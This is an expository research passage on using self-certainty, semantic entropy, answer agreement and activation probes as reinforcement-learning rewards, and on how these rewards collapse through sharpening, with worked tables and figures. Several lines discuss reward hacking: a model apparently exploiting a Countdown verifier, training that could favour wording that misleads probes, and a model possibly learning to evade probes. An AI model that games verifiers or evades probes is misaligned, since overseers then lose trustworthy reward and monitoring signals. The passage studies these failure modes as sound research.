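A score can separate right answers from wrong ones on a fixed model and still be a poor training objective, because training changes which answers the model gives. Lu and colleagues prove this for self-certainty with a small artificial model that can give three answers to one question. One is wrong and hesitant, one is right and fairly confident, and one is wrong and very confident. Training moves probability towards the more confident answers. The first two rows of the table below follow from their formulas at the start of training and at the point where the right answer is most likely. The third row shows the model later in training. We can also compute how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones at each point.

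| Stage | Hesitant, wrong | Confident, right | Very confident, wrong | AUROC of self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Peak | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Later | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Before training, the score would have tested as an almost perfect detector of errors, because the model rarely gave the very confident wrong answer. Training makes that answer common. Accuracy stops rising exactly when the score stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but self-certainty keeps increasing. Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows that a score with a near-perfect AUROC on the original model can stop detecting errors during training.

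Rewarding agreement leads to a similar problem through a process that He and colleagues call sharpening. In reinforcement learning, a penalty with strength β usually limits how far the model moves from a reference version. If the most common answer has probability *p*, the best the model can do in one round under this penalty is to change it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

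Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital 40% of the time, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 25%. With β = 1, three full rounds raise Sydney to 93%. Semantic entropy falls from 1.08 nats to 0.30, but the model knows no more about Australia. An error that semantic entropy could have detected has become a consistent one. A real training step moves the model in the same direction, but only part of the way. He et al. prove that if the most common answer stays the same and every step makes it more likely, the model ends up giving it every time.

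They also trained the same base model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using an entropy reward. Its greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in what it already answered.

Sharpening also explains why the early gains can be real. If a model's most common answer is right on 70% of questions but appears in only half the samples, making it appear every time raises single-answer accuracy towards 70%. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy minimisation helps only if the model already gives good solutions a useful probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions it will face.

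The same process affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often underconfident when they reason about mathematics, so a little sharpening may bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, but continued training makes them overconfident. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a group of questions, and its most common answer to each has a probability of 40%, those answers are right 40% of the time. After three rounds at β = 1, the model gives them with 93% confidence, but they are still right only 40% of the time. Semantic entropy also becomes less useful, because it is close to zero for both right and wrong answers.

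### Limiting the collapse

Training on fewer questions helps prevent collapse. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each, rewarding agreement with the most common answer. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. Smaller sets also changed the model less, with about half as much divergence from the original with 32 problems as with 512. Training on 32 problems improved results on two other benchmarks even when the most common answer was wrong on nearly all of them, so those gains can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems.

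This makes confidence rewards suitable for adapting a model to a small batch of questions, but they don't help a developer who wants a low-compute proxy for labeling many questions.

Another approach makes the reward harder to earn, so that a few very certain tokens are not enough. Lu and colleagues' own method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each response by self-certainty and averages their self-certainty within each of ten windows, which run from the most certain tokens to the least. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses to the same question. SIF also excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips questions on which all the eligible responses earn the same reward.

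In one comparison, SIF's accuracy fell from a peak of 73.4% to 72.7% at the end of training, while plain self-certainty's fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. Simpler changes were less effective. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain responses in each group raised peak accuracy, but accuracy later dropped to 6.1%. Randomly discarding 40% of the responses resulted in a final accuracy of 15.1%.

SIF's final models also beat models trained on reference answers for both versions of Qwen, by 3.1 and 1.5 points on average. Training with a reward that never checks answers is unlikely to improve mathematical ability more than training with one that does, so other changes in how the model writes may account for some of the gain. The length rule explains little of it, because adding it to plain self-certainty raised final accuracy by only 2.5 points. Lu and colleagues don't claim that SIF will always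 remain stable, and they tested models of at most 3 billion parameters.

*Two is better than one* combines self-certainty with agreement between sampled answers, so a template that scores well on one reward may not score well on the other. The rewards share a weakness, though, because a confident answer that every sample repeats scores well on both.

Checking answers outside the model avoids this weakness where a check exists. He and colleagues had models verify their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The reward's accuracy dropped around step 200, apparently because the model was exploiting the verifier, but then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, but a model asked for the capital of Australia doesn't find it easier to check its answer than to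 produce it. This remedy is therefore least available for the factual questions on which semantic entropy works best.

Developers who have correctness labels can use uncertainty to direct training without using it as the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes methods that use semantic entropy to weight each prompt and take the reward from a separate check. An inaccurate proxy then wastes some training on the wrong prompts but doesn't cause wrong answers to be rewarded.

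### Using a probe as the reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire used probes in training Gemma 3 12B to correct false statements in its own long answers. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro find factual claims in the answers and check them by web search, then trained the probes to imitate its judgements. Gemini's labels mark whether a claim has support, so the probes are closer to correctness probes than to semantic entropy probes. They also use a small attention mechanism to combine many tokens, whereas Kossen and colleagues' probes are linear.

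The method has four steps.

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. If a claim looks false, the model sees it in a new context and chooses to maintain it, retract it or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma model supplies.
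4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

The reward comes from probes that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. If the probes read the new model's own activations, training could raise the score by changing those activations without making the text more accurate. With a frozen copy, training can affect the score only by changing the text. Training could still favor wording that misleads the probes, which is one reason for including the ratings. Prasad and colleagues also argue that a small probe has fewer errors for a model to exploit than a large reward model.

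Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Both figures cover only scoring responses, not the Gemini labels used to train the probes. The probes also worked better than asking Gemma to grade itself from 1 to 10. When each method chose among 256 attempts to fix a false claim, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

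False claims fell by 58%, but most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. Of the 58 points, 35 came from placing the corrections in the text, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of its answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims without help. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less. Scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

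Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. When the reward probes selected the best of 32 attempts, the success rates were essentially the same with the original model's activations as with the trained model's. The probe that detects false claims also remained useful. On the trained model's ordinary answers, 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it flagged 61% of all false claims.

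This is good evidence that the reward still worked after 360 training steps, but the comparison of activations used a single training run. Gemini also graded the final results with much the same prompts that had produced the probes' labels, so any systematic error in those labels could also affect the evaluation. Manual checks by Prasad and colleagues reduce this concern, but the researchers accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

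A semantic entropy probe would need a different design. If it reads a frozen model at the last token of the prompt, its score depends only on the question. Using that score as the reward would give every answer in a GRPO group the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from it. Training could instead use the score to choose which behaviour to reward, such as abstaining when predicted entropy is high and answering when it is low. The model being trained can't influence the score, but the score becomes outdated as that model learns, just as fixed sampled labels do. Reading the trained model's current activations would keep the score up to date, but training could then distort it.

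### Checking the proxy as the model changes

A developer can check whether a probe still tracks semantic entropy during training by sampling ten fresh answers to each of 200 questions. These 2,000 answers are about as many as four training steps produced in Lu and colleagues' runs, which generated 512 responses per step. If the probe's AUROC had dropped well below its original level, the developer could refit it. Sampling a new training set of 2,000 questions, again with ten answers each, would take 20,000 answers, or about 39 steps' worth. That would add about a third to the responses generated in a 115-step run, but very little to a run of several thousand steps.

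Comparing the probe with fresh samples can't detect when the model has become more confident in a wrong answer. If sharpening raises the probability of the incorrect "Sydney" from 40% to 93%, sampled semantic entropy and an accurate probe's score both fall, so they still agree. The check therefore also needs some questions with reference answers. With 200 such questions and one answer to each, measured accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. That is too large to detect a slow decline between two checks, but a fall from 73% to zero, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment, would be obvious.
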